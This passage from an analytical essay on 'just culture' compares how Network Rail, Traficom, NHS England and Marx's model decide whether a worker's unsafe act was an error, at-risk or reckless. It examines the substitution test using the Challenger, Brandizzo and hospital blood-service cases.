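Parlett's version uses motive to resolve many of the cases that Reason left as "possible reckless violations". It separates Marx's two hospital workers. The technician turned off the lights for the patient's comfort, so her act would probably be classed as a contravention. The technologist skipped a safety check because she disliked her supervisor, which is much closer to personal benefit. But motive is a poor substitute for awareness of risk. Parlett's examples of reckless conduct include cutting corners to leave work early. A track worker who did that without realizing the danger would be in the same category as someone who put scrap rail across the line, although under the Model Penal Code he would be at most negligent.

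Network Rail's flowchart has no question about drugs or alcohol. It would class the Nairobi co-pilot's mishearing, taken alone, as a slip. But investigators must also apply the flowchart to any other unsafe acts they find, so they could judge his decision to take the drugs separately. The personal history test distinguishes a worker who keeps breaking procedures from a whole team that does so, perhaps while managers ignore it. Each verdict has consequences for the worker's manager as well as the worker. In Parlett's example, someone went near the line without a valid safe system of work. The investigators assign one action to that person's manager and another to the next manager up, who must review the case with the first manager.

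Network Rail still uses the approach, and its safety management system, with pages dated 2025, states that all its investigators are trained in the fair culture principles. In its *Safety Vision and Lifesaving Rules*, Network Rail promises staff that they will face negative consequences only if their actions are shown to be reckless. A great deal therefore depends on the finding of recklessness, and the rail union RMT has fought over it. Cash (2021), in *Network Rail Principles Fair Culture Information*, told RMT branches that the union had rejected a proposed overhaul because it believed the company wanted more disciplinary cases and easier dismissals. The union blamed the existing problems on managers who failed to apply the process properly. Lynch (2022), in *Network Rail Scotland’s Fair Culture Failures*, announced that the union was withdrawing from fair culture investigations of maintenance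 work in Scotland after one report made numerous findings of recklessness against front-line members. Dempsey (2025), in *Network Rail*, reported that the company would review the union's concerns about its recent guidance, so investigators may no longer be working from the 2013 wording. These accounts come from only one side, but they show that a flowchart doesn't prevent arguments about who was reckless.

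Finland's transport agency, Traficom, sorts violations by motive more finely. It adapted its aviation chart from one by Patrick Hudson. Users start at the opposite end from Reason's tree, by asking whether people followed all the procedures. If they did, the organization looks for lessons and nobody needs a reprimand. If they didn't, users work through the possible explanations. They may have thought they were following the procedures, or that everyone else would have done the same. They may have believed that the procedures would not get the job done, that their own way was better for the company, or that it was better for themselves. The last possibility is that they don't care about the organization's procedures.

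Each explanation comes with separate tasks for management, supervisors and the employees involved. If a violation served the employee's own interests, the employer discusses the motive with them before deciding on any measures. If the employee doesn't care about the procedures, the employer considers whether the person is suited to the industry, how they came to be hired and whether there were earlier signs of similar behavior. Network Rail's track worker who wanted to go home early would therefore be in a milder category than someone indifferent to the rules.

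Motives are hard to prove, though, and an employee who has seen either chart knows that the most favorable answer is to say they were acting for the company's benefit. Parlett tells investigators who don't believe an answer to decide on the balance of probability. Traficom offers its undated chart as an example rather than a requirement, and it is unclear how many Finnish aviation companies use it now.

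### The NHS versions

England's National Health Service has replaced its version of the tree twice. To reduce unnecessary suspensions, the National Patient Safety Agency based the original, the Incident Decision Tree, on Reason's work. According to Personnel Today, government auditors had found that the NHS excluded more than 1,000 clinical staff from work between April 2001 and July 2002, at an estimated cost of £29 million. The NHS excluded some of them despite evidence that the failures were systemic.

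NHS England's *A just culture guide*, which took over in 2018, has five tests: deliberate harm, health, foresight, substitution and mitigating circumstances. The health test separates substance abuse from physical and mental illness, and illness leads to a process likely to include occupational health instead of a verdict about blame. A less obvious change is in the foresight test, where managers ask whether the person knowingly departed from a workable protocol. If not, the guide advises against singling the person out, and the process ends. Only people who knowingly broke a protocol go on to the substitution test, whereas Reason used that test mainly for people who had not. The guide therefore has no equivalent of his "possible negligent error". For the technologist in Marx's primer who forgot about a patient's own donated blood after an interruption, the process would have ended before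 managers considered what her colleagues would have done.

The current version is NHS England's *Being fair tool*, published in May 2025. The Academy for Healthcare Science confirmed the change in *NHS England launch “Being Fair” tool for fair responses to safety incidents*, and Britain's nursing regulator links to the tool in its guidance. Managers may use it only if a safety review that examines the whole system has raised concerns about an individual, whether or not the review is complete. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team must use it together. Before they begin, they consider who was hurt, what those people need and who must provide it, which are the questions Dekker would ask in place of Reason's.

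In the new tool, the substitution test comes first. If comparable colleagues would have acted the same way, managers continue the wider review but stop assessing the individual, unless they still suspect recklessness, willful neglect or malice. In Reason's tree, a nurse who knowingly took the same shortcut as everyone else on the ward could be judged to have committed a "possible reckless violation" before anyone asked whether colleagues did the same.

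NHS England also dropped the question about knowingly departing from a protocol. Managers instead ask whether there is any suggestion of recklessness, willful neglect or an intention to cause harm, terms that the tool doesn't define. The change puts people who make honest errors at greater risk of discipline, which now depends heavily on what managers think their colleagues would have done. Suppose a nurse overlooks a workable protocol, and the managers conclude that her colleagues would not have done so. If she had normal training and supervision, was healthy and had no significant mitigating circumstances, the last step permits disciplinary action, even though she broke no rule on purpose. The 2018 guide would have ended the process in her favor.

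## The substitution test

According to *Consequences 7*, an aviation safety tutorial from SKYbrary, the comparison with a colleague in Reason's decision tree comes from Neil Johnston, a human factors specialist and Aer Lingus training captain. Johnston proposed it in 1995 for accidents and serious incidents in which one person's unsafe act clearly played a part. As *Engineering a Safety Culture* presents it, the investigator imagines replacing that person with someone from the same field who has comparable qualifications and experience, then asks whether the substitute is likely to "have behaved any differently", given how events unfolded and "were perceived by those involved in real time". If not, Johnston thought that assigning blame would only obscure the system's faults and "blame one of the victims".

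Reason added a question for the person's colleagues: in the same circumstances, "could you be sure that you would not have committed" the same or a similar unsafe act? If they couldn't be sure, he considered blame inappropriate. He called the question a useful addition, but it excuses many people who would fail Johnston's test.

A technologist in Marx's primer forgot, after an interruption, that a patient had donated blood for their own use. Suppose competent technologists make this slip after one in every hundred such interruptions. She fails Johnston's test because a substitute would very probably have remembered, but she passes Reason's because no honest colleague could be sure of remembering. The same is true of almost any slip, because competent people make each particular slip only rarely. An investigator who took Johnston's question literally would therefore blame people for the acts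 that Reason considered least blameworthy. Investigators can avoid this by comparing how likely she and her colleagues were to forget. If the chances are about the same, nothing about her in particular explains the error.

The two questions usually lead to the same conclusion about deliberate choices. If nine in ten mechanics take a shortcut, a substitute probably would too, and few mechanics could be sure of refusing. The conclusions may differ if the mechanics overrate themselves, because someone who takes the shortcut most weeks may believe that he would have followed the procedure on the day of the accident.

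Elsewhere in the chapter, Reason asks whether a well-motivated, equally competent and comparably qualified colleague could make the same kind of error, or already has. One such colleague is enough for the person to pass the test. Reason quotes a British Airways policy that reserved discipline for actions or risks that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken. This standard is also lenient, but a careless colleague's example wouldn't help the person being judged, because only prudent employees count.

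### From the comparison to the verdict

Johnston's conclusion about blame depends on an argument with three steps:

1. A comparable person in the same situation would probably have done the same thing.
2. The cause of the act therefore lies in the situation and not in the person.
3. Blaming the person is therefore pointless, because a replacement would act the same way, or unfair, because they behaved no worse than others would have.

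The result of the substitution test depends on which of the person's traits and circumstances the substitute shares. Johnston mentions only field, qualifications and experience. If the substitute is also as careless as the person, everyone passes. But if the substitute shares nothing beyond Johnston's three criteria, investigators end up comparing a nurse at the end of a double shift with one who has just slept. A sensible rule is to add only the conditions the job imposed on the person. The substitute would then share the fatigue from a double shift that the hospital scheduled, but not the fatigue from a late party.

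Ambition and fear are harder to assign, because employers encourage both. If a company promotes people who meet their deadlines, any substitute would feel pressure to meet them too. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person*, points out that even the law's reasonable person can be afraid. Under the criminal defense of duress, a justified fear of a grave threat may excuse an act without making it right. Few bosses make threats that serious, but the distinction between excusing an act and making it right is still useful at work. A technologist who skips a safety check because her supervisor humiliates everyone who asks for help has a partial excuse, though she should still have done the check. The technologist who forged a colleague's initials simply disliked her supervisor, and a substitute wouldn't share that dislike.

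### Who answers the question

Reason would have a jury of the person's peers decide. But when asked whether they could be sure they wouldn't have done the same, they may have to admit, perhaps in front of their managers, that they might break a rule. People can safely admit that they sometimes forget things, but admitting to a shortcut is riskier, so a jury may deny a habit that all its members share. Friends of the person, or colleagues who expect to need the same leniency one day, may instead be too generous.

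Jurors who lack good information about what others do may also fall back on stereotypes. Parlett warns Network Rail's investigators not to assume, for example, that signallers never want to help maintenance. Courts have the same problem when they apply the reasonable person standard. Gardner cites the legal scholar Mayo Moran, who found that courts often excuse boys for yielding to the temptation of dangerous play but routinely reject similar excuses from girls. In its current tool, NHS England asks managers to consider a worker's background, including cultural differences and differences in training between organizations and countries. Records of what colleagues did in similar situations would be better evidence than guesses about what they would do.

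Jurors usually know the outcome, too. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was easier to foresee than it was. Unlike outcome bias, it distorts jurors' view of what the person could have known when deciding. They therefore overestimate their own chances of spotting the danger, which makes the person more likely to fail the test. Johnston asks jurors to consider events as people perceived them in real time, but jurors can't forget the outcome on request. An employer could instead give workers at another site the facts without the outcome and ask what they would do next. Those workers might still guess that something went wrong, unless the employer also gave them cases in which nothing did.

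### When the whole group shares a dangerous habit

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's rocket boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. They feared that cold would affect the rubber O-rings that kept hot gases from escaping between the booster segments. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

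The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) studied an archive that included more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she concluded that the actions a presidential commission had mistaken for violations followed NASA's rules. Many people believed that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but Vaughan traced the disaster to a process that began years earlier, which she calls the normalization of deviance. In this process, a group gradually comes to accept as normal what it would once have treated as a warning.

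At first, the engineers predicted that the boosters would perform without such problems. When boosters came back damaged, the engineers and managers responsible for them treated the damage as an increased risk, analyzed it, found and fixed a local cause, and classified the boosters as an "Acceptable Risk". That judgment became the baseline for assessing the next piece of damage. Most flights had no booster problems, and those that occurred seemed random and grew worse only gradually. Concern about cost and schedule discouraged the group from stopping flights long enough to run more tests, and following every procedure reassured them that their assessments were correct. Senior officials had 60 million shuttle parts to worry about and relied on the group's analysis.

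If an investigator had applied the substitution test to one of these engineers in 1985, the engineer would almost certainly have passed, because a comparable engineer with the same training and data would also have recommended launching, as the group repeatedly did. Every member of the group could have passed the test without the boosters being any less dangerous.

The same history shows how easily hindsight could mislead a jury. After the disaster, two investigators who weren't engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a conclusive correlation. The engineers had the data but never made that chart, and anyone who has seen it will find it hard to believe that they themselves could have failed to think of it. According to Vaughan, signals that later looked undeniable had seemed weak, mixed or routine at the time.

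The result also depends on whom investigators count as a peer. A Thiokol manager who approved the launch might pass if the substitute were another manager under the same pressure, but would fail if it were one of the company's engineers, who had initially recommended against launching. Even the engineers shared some of the group's assumptions. All but one left the final teleconference expecting more damage but no catastrophe, and the one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing, in keeping with NASA's norms about who could speak.

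Much of each engineer's situation consisted of what the other engineers had already accepted, so attributing the cause to the situation rather than the people is too simple. If a substitute would have done the same, the cause is probably not specific to one person, but the group may still have contributed to it.

Sometimes the equipment explains the behavior. Catino (2026), in *Inevitable violations?*, describes British Rail workers who coupled wagons in the 1990s. A rule prohibited them from standing between two wagons if either was moving. Many couplings were too short to connect when the buffers were fully extended, so in practice the workers, and anyone who replaced them, had to stand between the wagons as they eased together.

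Catino's main railway case is less clear. Shortly before midnight on August 30, 2023, a train traveling at about 100 km/h killed five maintenance workers at Brandizzo station in Italy. The railway's head of operations there had let them start work without authorization from the traffic controller, who refused three times by phone, the last time as the accident was happening. The head of operations may have mistaken a train that had just passed for the last one due. Starting early was very common, and in the following days workers sent hundreds of reports of similar practices to the judiciary and unions. Catino considers violations like these inevitable when rules don't fit the work. That description fits the British wagon workers better, because the Brandizzo crew could have waited, though the railway might then have faced delays and financial penalties.

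Whether the head of operations passes the test depends on how investigators describe what he did. Many of his colleagues would probably have started early to finish on time, but fewer might have done so while the controller was still refusing permission. A broad description of an act makes the test easier to pass, so before investigators ask what others would have done, they should settle on a description that includes the warnings the person received.

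### Excusing the individual or indicting the group

Passing the test is a good excuse for people who failed to see a danger that their competent colleagues also missed. It is a much weaker excuse for someone who saw the danger and went along with the group, because the test may then show only that many people are at fault. Punishing only one of them is unfair, but that person may still deserve punishment.

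Vaughan also separates whether punishment works from whether people deserve it. She argues that punishment alone won't prevent a recurrence, because the next person in the job will face the same pressures. Yet she calls punishment appropriate and believes people must answer for actions that cause social harm. She would also let regulators require top administrators to match their goals to their resources, because those goals create much of the pressure to cut corners.

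NASA's later history supports Vaughan's warning about recurrence. In 2003, a piece of foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage caused the shuttle to break apart during reentry, killing all seven crew members. According to Columbia Magazine, the official report echoed the Challenger findings. However, Vaughan had been on the investigation board, so the report is not independent support for her theory.

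When someone passes the test, the employer still has to examine the group. Britain's nursing regulator, the NMC, similarly advises in *Promote a culture of openness and learning* that if someone similar would have made the same decision, there are probably wider issues to address. The aviation consultancy Baines Simmons (2009) adds a "routine test", which asks whether the same thing happens often to the individual or to the organization. Parlett notes that routine rule-breaking often goes unnoticed until an accident or audit, and that it becomes more likely when managers tolerate it. Those managers had more power to stop the habit than the worker on duty, and their share of the responsibility should reflect that.

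### Why failing the test does not prove fault

People can also fail the substitution test through no fault of their own. The technician who made the wiring error at Clapham Junction is one example. Comparing him with a well-trained colleague shows that he lacked training, which his employer was responsible for providing.

For this reason, NHS England has managers ask three more questions when colleagues would have acted differently, or when managers are unsure. Did the person receive the same training as their peers? Have the managers considered the person's experience and background? Was supervision in line with expected practice? If any answer is no or unknown, the managers talk to the person's supervisor or education lead, then usually proceed as if the person had passed the substitution test. Parlett has investigators check whether the worker had been "thrown in at the deep end" and how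 the company came to appoint them to the role.

A well-trained person can fail the test because of an ordinary slip, as the technologist who forgot about the donated blood does under Johnston's wording. A failure is a reason to find out how the person differed from their colleagues, and the difference may be bad luck.

### The usual person and the reasonable person

The reasonable person in the law of negligence represents what people ought to do, which may be quite different from what they usually do, as the legal scholar Glanville Williams explained in a 1961 article reprinted as UEFAP's *The Law of Negligence*. Williams observed that if ordinary standards were conclusive, courts could not use their influence to improve them. Lawyers often call the reasonable person the man on the Clapham omnibus, after a London bus route. Although the name suggests someone average, a defendant can't call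 the passengers as witnesses to say that they would have done the same. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 that such evidence is misconceived, according to a summary by the law firm Napthens.

Jurors also aren't supposed to ask what they themselves would have done, though Reason wants peers to ask almost exactly that. Williams explained that jurors might not have acted as prudently as they now think they should have.

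The legal standard deals with shared habits much better than the substitution test. A court could ask whether the shuttle engineers should have compared temperature with damage, even though nobody in the group did. But the standard is too strict to use for discipline. A driver with a clean 25-year record must still pay damages if he injures someone during a momentary lapse. Williams also describes the master of a small vessel on the Thames who fainted at the wheel after eating bad tinned salmon. The court found him negligent because he had not arranged for someone else on deck to take over in time. Making him pay for the collision may be defensible, since somebody has to bear the cost, but dismissing him for fainting would be hard to justify.

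Evidence cannot settle what is reasonable in the way it can settle what is usual. Williams called the reasonable man "a phantom" reflecting the ideals of the judge or jury. Gardner argues that the reasonable person is simply someone whose conduct is justified, so the standard is only as good as the views of the people applying it. The substitution test at least involves a factual question that investigators can check against records.

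Some employers mix the question of what colleagues usually do with the question of what they ought to do. The question in Network Rail's flowchart is whether others would have done the same thing, but Parlett tells investigators to consider what a "reasonable" peer "acting sensibly" would have done. On a crew where everyone cuts corners, the answer to the flowchart's question is yes, but a sensible peer might have refused. Employers would do better to ask the two questions separately.

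| | Colleagues would probably have done the same | Colleagues would probably have acted differently |
|---|---|---|
| The act was reasonable | No fault; look for ways to make the situation safer | No fault; find out why colleagues act differently |
| The act was unreasonable | A shared failing; examine the managers and the group before singling anyone out | Check for a slip, poor training or weak supervision before finding fault |

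## Marx's three kinds of behavior and the response to each

Marx built his model around the question of whether a person who broke a rule knew how dangerous that was, which neither Reason's tree nor the substitution test settles. In the model's best-known form, managers console someone who made a human error, coach someone whose behavior was at-risk and punish someone who was reckless.

### From four labels to three behaviors

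In his 2001 primer, Marx started from four labels that people already used for blameworthy conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. He defined human error broadly, as any case in which someone should have acted differently and inadvertently caused, or could have caused, a bad outcome. A rule violation is intentional if the person knew the rule and chose to break it, whether or not the choice was dangerous.

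Marx used three cases from hospital blood services to show that the labels overlap. In the mildest, a technologist was interrupted and forgot about a patient's own donated blood. Her error never reached the patient because the colleague who was due to issue the units saw a computer warning and held them back. In another case, a technician labeled her tubes at the nurses' station. In the third, a technologist skipped a two-person check and forged a colleague's initials.

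| Label | Forgotten units | Mislabeled tube | Forged initials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the criminal sense |
| Intentional rule violation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | No | No | Yes |

Negligence applies in every column, so an employer that disciplines people for negligence would treat a forgotten detail the same as a forged safety check. (Under civil law the forger was technically not negligent, because she caused no damage.) A policy against intentional violations would put the technician in the same group as the forger, since only recklessness distinguishes them.

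The phrase "at-risk behaviors" appears in the primer's conclusion, but Marx didn't yet use it as a category. By the time of his 2007 PSNet interview, it had replaced two of the old labels. Some negligent acts, such as writing an extra zero on a prescription, became human errors. Others that involve a choice became at-risk behavior, such as when a nurse skips the second identity check because she is sure she knows the patient. Most intentional violations also became at-risk behavior, but they were reckless if the person knew that the risk was serious and unjustified. Marx's example of recklessness is a drunk driver, who doesn't intend to hit the minivan beside him but knowingly endangers the people in it.

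Each kind of behavior also calls for a different change to the workplace, according to *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, a guide from the American patient-safety organization ECRI.

| Behavior | Response to the person | Response to the workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Console | Redesign the task so that errors are rarer or do less harm |
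| At-risk behavior | Coach | Remove obstacles to the safe choice and rewards for the unsafe one |
| Reckless behavior | Punish | Add safeguards where they would help |

Coaching is a conversation in which a manager helps someone see a risk they had missed or underrated, and finds out why they took the shortcut. Repeating the rule is not enough, because they usually know it already. ECRI distinguishes coaching from counseling, which is often the first step toward dismissal, and wants managers to coach whenever they see a shortcut instead of waiting for an accident.

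Under Marx's scheme, the hospital would console the technologist who forgot about the donated units. Marx suggests that staff could also recheck the computer order after any interruption, much as pilots repeat a checklist. The technician's manager would console her for picking up the wrong tube, which was a slip, but would coach her about leaving the bedside with unlabeled blood. The hospital could also print labels at the bedside. The technologist who forged the initials would face discipline, though her manager might still ask why the only available checker was a supervisor she avoided.

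Marx expects hospital managers to name at-risk behavior as the biggest contributor to harm, and ECRI calls it an organization's "greatest safety challenge". Neither gives figures, but their explanation is plausible. A slip is usually a single event, whereas a shortcut that saves time becomes a habit that colleagues copy. Hospitals may even reward the shortcut, and colleagues may admire a nurse for handling six new admissions in one shift and not ask which steps she left out.

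### Judging by the rule or by the risk

Rule-based discipline depends on whether the person broke a rule and, in more lenient versions, whether they did so on purpose. Risk-based discipline, which Marx prefers, depends on what the person understood about the danger. He includes two airline policies that show how much the choice between the two approaches matters.

Under a large American airline's 1996 policy, an employee whose violation of company procedure caused a mishap was suspended for five days without pay, and dismissed for a second offense within eighteen months. An employee who made an error of judgment and reported it within ten minutes also lost five days' pay. Anyone whose negligence caused a mishap was fired. An international airline instead promised not to blame staff who reported mishaps, even if they had breached standard procedures. The exceptions were deliberate violence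 or damage, reckless disregard for safety, and failure to report. If the hospital followed the American policy, it would suspend the technician or even dismiss her, but under the international one she would be protected if she told the whole story.

Marx argues that some violations are right. The rules in medicine and aviation are so numerous and overlapping that they cannot fit every situation, and a doctor may have to break one to save a patient. *Just Culture* (2019), a Nebraska Coalition for Patient Safety training course adapted with permission from material by Marx's company, gives an example. A hospital requires staff to use hand gel whenever they enter or leave a patient's room, with no exceptions. A nurse sees a frail patient across the hall climbing out of bed, runs over without using the gel and catches her as she begins to fall. In a second version, the nurse also accidentally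 touches a wound on the patient's arm, and the patient later dies of an infection carried from the first room. The nurse made the same choice for the same reason in both versions, so a manager who approves of it in the first should also approve of it in the second.

Rule-based discipline also misses people who cause harm by following the rules. Marx mentions the disgruntled employee who knowingly follows a flawed procedure to damage the company.

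Marx also argues that violations are too common to punish. They featured in more than half of maintenance mishaps at the American airline, and he cites a carrier that found the same for its pilots' errors. An airline can fix such habits only if staff admit to them. In his account, staff first report faulty equipment, then one another's errors, then their own errors, and finally their own violations. A rule-based policy is likely to keep them from reporting those violations.

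The airline figures show that violations were common, but not how dangerous they were, because Marx gives no figure for jobs that went well. If mechanics broke some procedure on half of all jobs, about half of the mishaps would involve a violation even if the violations were harmless.

Marx also appeals to people's sense of justice. Drivers resent someone who weaves between lanes much more than someone who merely speeds, so he concludes, citing his own 1998 law school paper, that they judge the risk rather than the rule violation. The argument is a little awkward for him because people also react strongly to outcomes, and he treats that reaction as a bias to overcome.

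Rules have advantages that Marx's approach gives up. In the PSNet interview, he concedes that punishing every knowing violation would be the easy way to draw a clear line. A rule may also reflect accidents that the person following it has never seen. The technician was new to the job, so she had more reason to trust the labeling procedure than her own judgment about safety. Risk-based discipline would excuse her for not knowing this the first time, but not after coaching, which is meant to teach her.

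### Deliberate harm and the three duties

Marx later added two behaviors above recklessness, both taken from the Model Penal Code: causing harm on purpose, which is never justified, and causing it knowingly, which sometimes is. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) summarizes this version, which he published in 2019. Barr, Snyder and Brondum (2023), in *Developing Strong Action Plans to Improve Patient Safety*, teach that knowingly causing harm is justifiable only rarely, as the lesser evil. For example, a surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a life knows that the patient will lose the leg.

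Marx's company also sells a flowchart, the Just Culture Algorithm, in which managers first decide which of three duties the employee may have breached. One is the duty to avoid causing unjustifiable risk or harm. The Nebraska Coalition for Patient Safety illustrates it with a nurse who reaches a bedside with two unlabeled syringes in her pocket. She prepared one of them herself and doesn't know where the other came from. She remembers that hers held 2 ml, so she uses the one with 2 ml rather than the one with 1.5 ml. She has endangered the patient whether or not the hospital has a rule about labels. Her behavior was at-risk if she believed that the volume was enough to identify the drug, but reckless if she realized that she was guessing about something that might kill the patient.

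The duty to follow a procedural rule applies when the employer has specified how to do the job. The nurse who ran across the hall breached the hand-gel rule, but she had a good reason. The technician also breached procedure, and the technologist who forged the initials both breached procedure and endangered a patient.

The remaining duty is to produce an outcome, and the employee decides how. The Nebraska example is a medical records clerk who has a three-month-old baby and is often late for work. He is on a final warning when an accident closes the freeway and traps him for about half an hour. Television reports confirm his story. The coalition leaves trainees to work out the answer. By Marx's usual standard, the clerk made no bad choice that morning unless he left home with no time to spare, but he still failed to arrive on time.

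An employer can relax this duty by tolerating some failures. Barr and colleagues describe a hospital that allows three late arrivals a quarter before counseling begins. A nurse who has already been late twice stops to help an elderly man with a flat tire and arrives fifteen minutes late. She is still within the limit, so her manager doesn't have to decide whether helping him was a good enough reason.

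This approach works for punctuality because lateness usually does little harm and employees can mostly prevent it. It would work badly for patient safety because nurses can control how carefully they check a drug but can still slip. A duty never to give the wrong drug would bring back the outcome-based discipline that Marx rejected in the Parkland points scheme.

### Where at-risk behavior ends

Whether to coach or punish someone depends on what they believed about the risk. ECRI describes an internal "risk monitor" that alerts people during reckless behavior but not during at-risk behavior. At-risk choices are often meant to help patients or colleagues, while reckless ones are often selfish. Motive doesn't reliably separate the two, though, because a selfish person may sincerely think a shortcut is safe.

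Suppose a nurse skips a drug check so that she can leave on time. If she has persuaded herself that the check never catches anything, she doesn't see the risk, and her manager should coach her, however convenient her belief is. Now suppose she knows that skipping the check might well kill someone but sincerely thinks that getting home early is worth it. Read literally, Marx's definition makes this at-risk behavior too, because she wrongly believes that the risk is justified. That can't be right, because she would escape punishment more easily if she cared less about her patients. The Model Penal Code avoids the problem by comparing her conduct with what a law-abiding person would do.

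The Nebraska Coalition for Patient Safety also has managers consider what a reasonable person would have done, along with what the person involved perceived and what risks the organization's leaders tolerate. Its training material uses "the reasonable person" to separate at-risk from reckless behavior. But managers who used that standard for everything would punish people for dangers they had honestly failed to notice. Managers would do better to use the person's own beliefs to decide what danger the person saw, and a reasonable colleague's judgment to decide whether the person had a good enough reason to accept it.

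Willful blindness is easier to deal with. A nurse who stops opening safety bulletins because she suspects her shortcut is dangerous is already aware of the risk, like the shooter who avoids checking his gun. If she stops because she is busy and the danger has never occurred to her, she needs coaching. To judge which case applies, her manager can look at what she had read before, whether colleagues had warned her and whether she hid what she was doing.

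Concealing a violation does not prove that a person understood its risk. The technologist who forged her colleague's initials clearly knew that she was breaking a rule and that someone would object, but she might have thought the second check was a formality. Marx says only that it "could likely be shown" that she knew the risk. The best evidence that she did is the nature of the check, since anyone who issues blood knows why a second person confirms that it is the right unit. The forgery also made skipping the check more dangerous, because an empty box might have prompted somebody to do it.

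Managers often compare a person's behavior with what other staff do. Investigators at Patient Safety Solutions use a version of the substitution test, and usually treat the behavior of anyone who passes as at-risk. They have often thought a nurse who turned down an alarm was reckless, then found that many others on the unit did the same. ECRI goes further and says that reckless people know their behavior is not the norm. A shared habit is good evidence that a person saw nothing wrong with it, but the definition of recklessness shouldn't depend on what others do. Surgeons who drank before operating would be reckless even if everyone in their department did it.

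In the PSNet interview, Marx says that local culture ultimately decides what counts as reckless. He says everyone would call a doctor reckless for not scrubbing before an operation, yet doctors visiting patients on the wards follow official hand-hygiene standards only about half the time, and hospitals accept it. If a hospital declares a practice reckless but doesn't act against people who continue it, staff will notice and go back to treating it as normal. This describes how norms change, but it also means that the worst hospitals can have the most lenient standards.

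Even people who use Marx's terms can disagree about a well-documented case. The Betsy Lehman Center's interview with a just culture specialist, *Barbara Olson on using a system of workplace justice to support safety*, places human error and at-risk behavior at the center of the debate about RaDonda Vaught, the nurse who gave a patient a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative. ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse* argues that she breached at least two of the three duties and that her behavior was at-risk, reckless or potentially both. Vaught made several choices, and each has to be judged separately. A single choice can't be both at-risk and reckless, because she either knew that the risk was serious and unjustified or she didn't.

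### When coaching has not worked

In an interview for PSNet, the physician Robert Wachter asked Marx about a nurse who keeps skipping an identity check despite counseling. Marx talked about rules, exceptions and culture but did not say how many conversations should come before a penalty.

After one good coaching session, the nurse can no longer say that nobody told her about the risk, though she may still say she wasn't convinced. If sincere disbelief always makes behavior at-risk rather than reckless, her manager could go on coaching her forever. New Zealand's aviation regulator, the CAA, deals with this by listing "repetitive at-risk" behavior separately, with remedial or punitive action as possible responses. This is sensible, because an employer doesn't have to prove that someone is reckless to stop them from endangering others. It does mean admitting that the penalty is for refusing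 to change rather than for consciously disregarding the risk.

The CAA defines recklessness as conscious disregard of "substantial or unjustifiable risk", whereas Marx requires the risk to be both substantial and unjustifiable. Read literally, the CAA's definition could include a pilot who accepts a substantial but justified risk during a rescue.

A manager also has to find out what causes repeated errors before punishing anyone for them. Marx separates errors that come from a badly designed task from those that come from the person, who may be distracted by a crisis at home or still shaken by an earlier error. For the person, he recommends retraining, support or a different job, and he treats none of these as punishment.

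The Nebraska Coalition for Patient Safety describes a new hospital employee who left tourniquets on six patients in two months after drawing their blood. Her laboratory director reminded her twice, then threatened her annual bonus. At her previous workplace, staff used blood pressure cuffs and left them on. The hospital's tourniquets were the same light blue as the patients' gowns, and long sleeves often hid them. She had suggested a different color and a fixed number of tourniquets in each tray, but the director insisted that the process wasn't the problem. The hospital had already fired her predecessor for the same error. Her errors were lapses even though she repeated them, and the threat to her bonus did not make the tourniquets easier to see.

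Another nurse in the training material made three medication errors in two months after bypassing a barcode scanner. Her colleagues confirmed that the scanner often gave false error messages, but they normally followed the policy of having two nurses independently check the drug and the patient before bypassing it. She made the same choice repeatedly, and her colleagues' practice shows that she had a safer option. Her manager has a much better case for a penalty if someone has already coached her, though the hospital should also fix the scanner.

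### Penalties for skipped hand hygiene

Two years after the interview, Wachter and Peter Pronovost, a Johns Hopkins anesthesiologist known for his work on medical checklists, proposed an answer to Wachter's question in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009). They wanted hospitals to suspend clinicians who repeatedly ignored established safety practices, and their main example was hand hygiene. Wachter wrote on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog (2009) that hand hygiene rates at most hospitals were between 30 and 70 percent, although he saw gel dispensers every two feet. He added that his hospital would suspend him for not signing his discharge dictations, but he could go five years without cleaning his hands and face no consequences.

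Under the proposed penalties, clinicians who persistently failed to clean their hands would undergo retraining and lose a week of patient care and pay, according to Infection Control Today's *Preventing Medical Errors*. Surgeons who repeatedly skipped the "time out", a final check before an operation, would lose two weeks. The hospital would first have to try to fix the underlying system problems and to retrain and counsel the person. Neerukonda (2011), in *Medical Error and Individual Accountability*, notes that the penalties were meant to be consistent for physicians, nurses and technicians. Marx had found that hospital staff viewed accountability very differently depending on whether a doctor or a nurse skipped hand hygiene.

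Focusing on habitual offenders helps solve a problem in applying Marx's categories. One missed use of hand gel seldom hurts anyone, so the risk is hard to call substantial. A doctor who misses it several times a day for years creates a much larger risk. If the doctor knows this and carries on, the habit may be reckless even though no single omission is.

Dekker and Hugh (2010) objected to the proposal in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published it. They said that in a two-year study of a large facility, penalties had led people to conceal undesirable behavior rather than stop it, and intervention by peers had worked better. They also asked who had the authority to draw the line between blameworthy and blameless acts, which is Dekker's objection to Marx's categories in general.

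*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) followed an anonymous organization with 1,400 employees. At first, operators had to report incidents to their line managers, who usually responded with reminders, reprimands or retraining. About six months into the study, operators could instead report confidentially to a safety team made up of fellow operators. Reports became more numerous and more informative. Under the old system, operators had confessed readily but said as little as possible, to end the matter quickly. One admitted that he had given an untrue account with his manager's encouragement.

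This is good evidence that punishment can make reports less honest, but weaker evidence about suspending doctors who won't clean their hands. The organization's usual measures were milder than suspension and followed incidents that managers often attributed to human error. The organization also changed who received the reports, and operators said they reported more often, mainly because they could now make a difference, not because they no longer feared punishment. Most importantly, managers there relied on operators to tell them what had happened, whereas an observer can see whether a doctor uses the gel.

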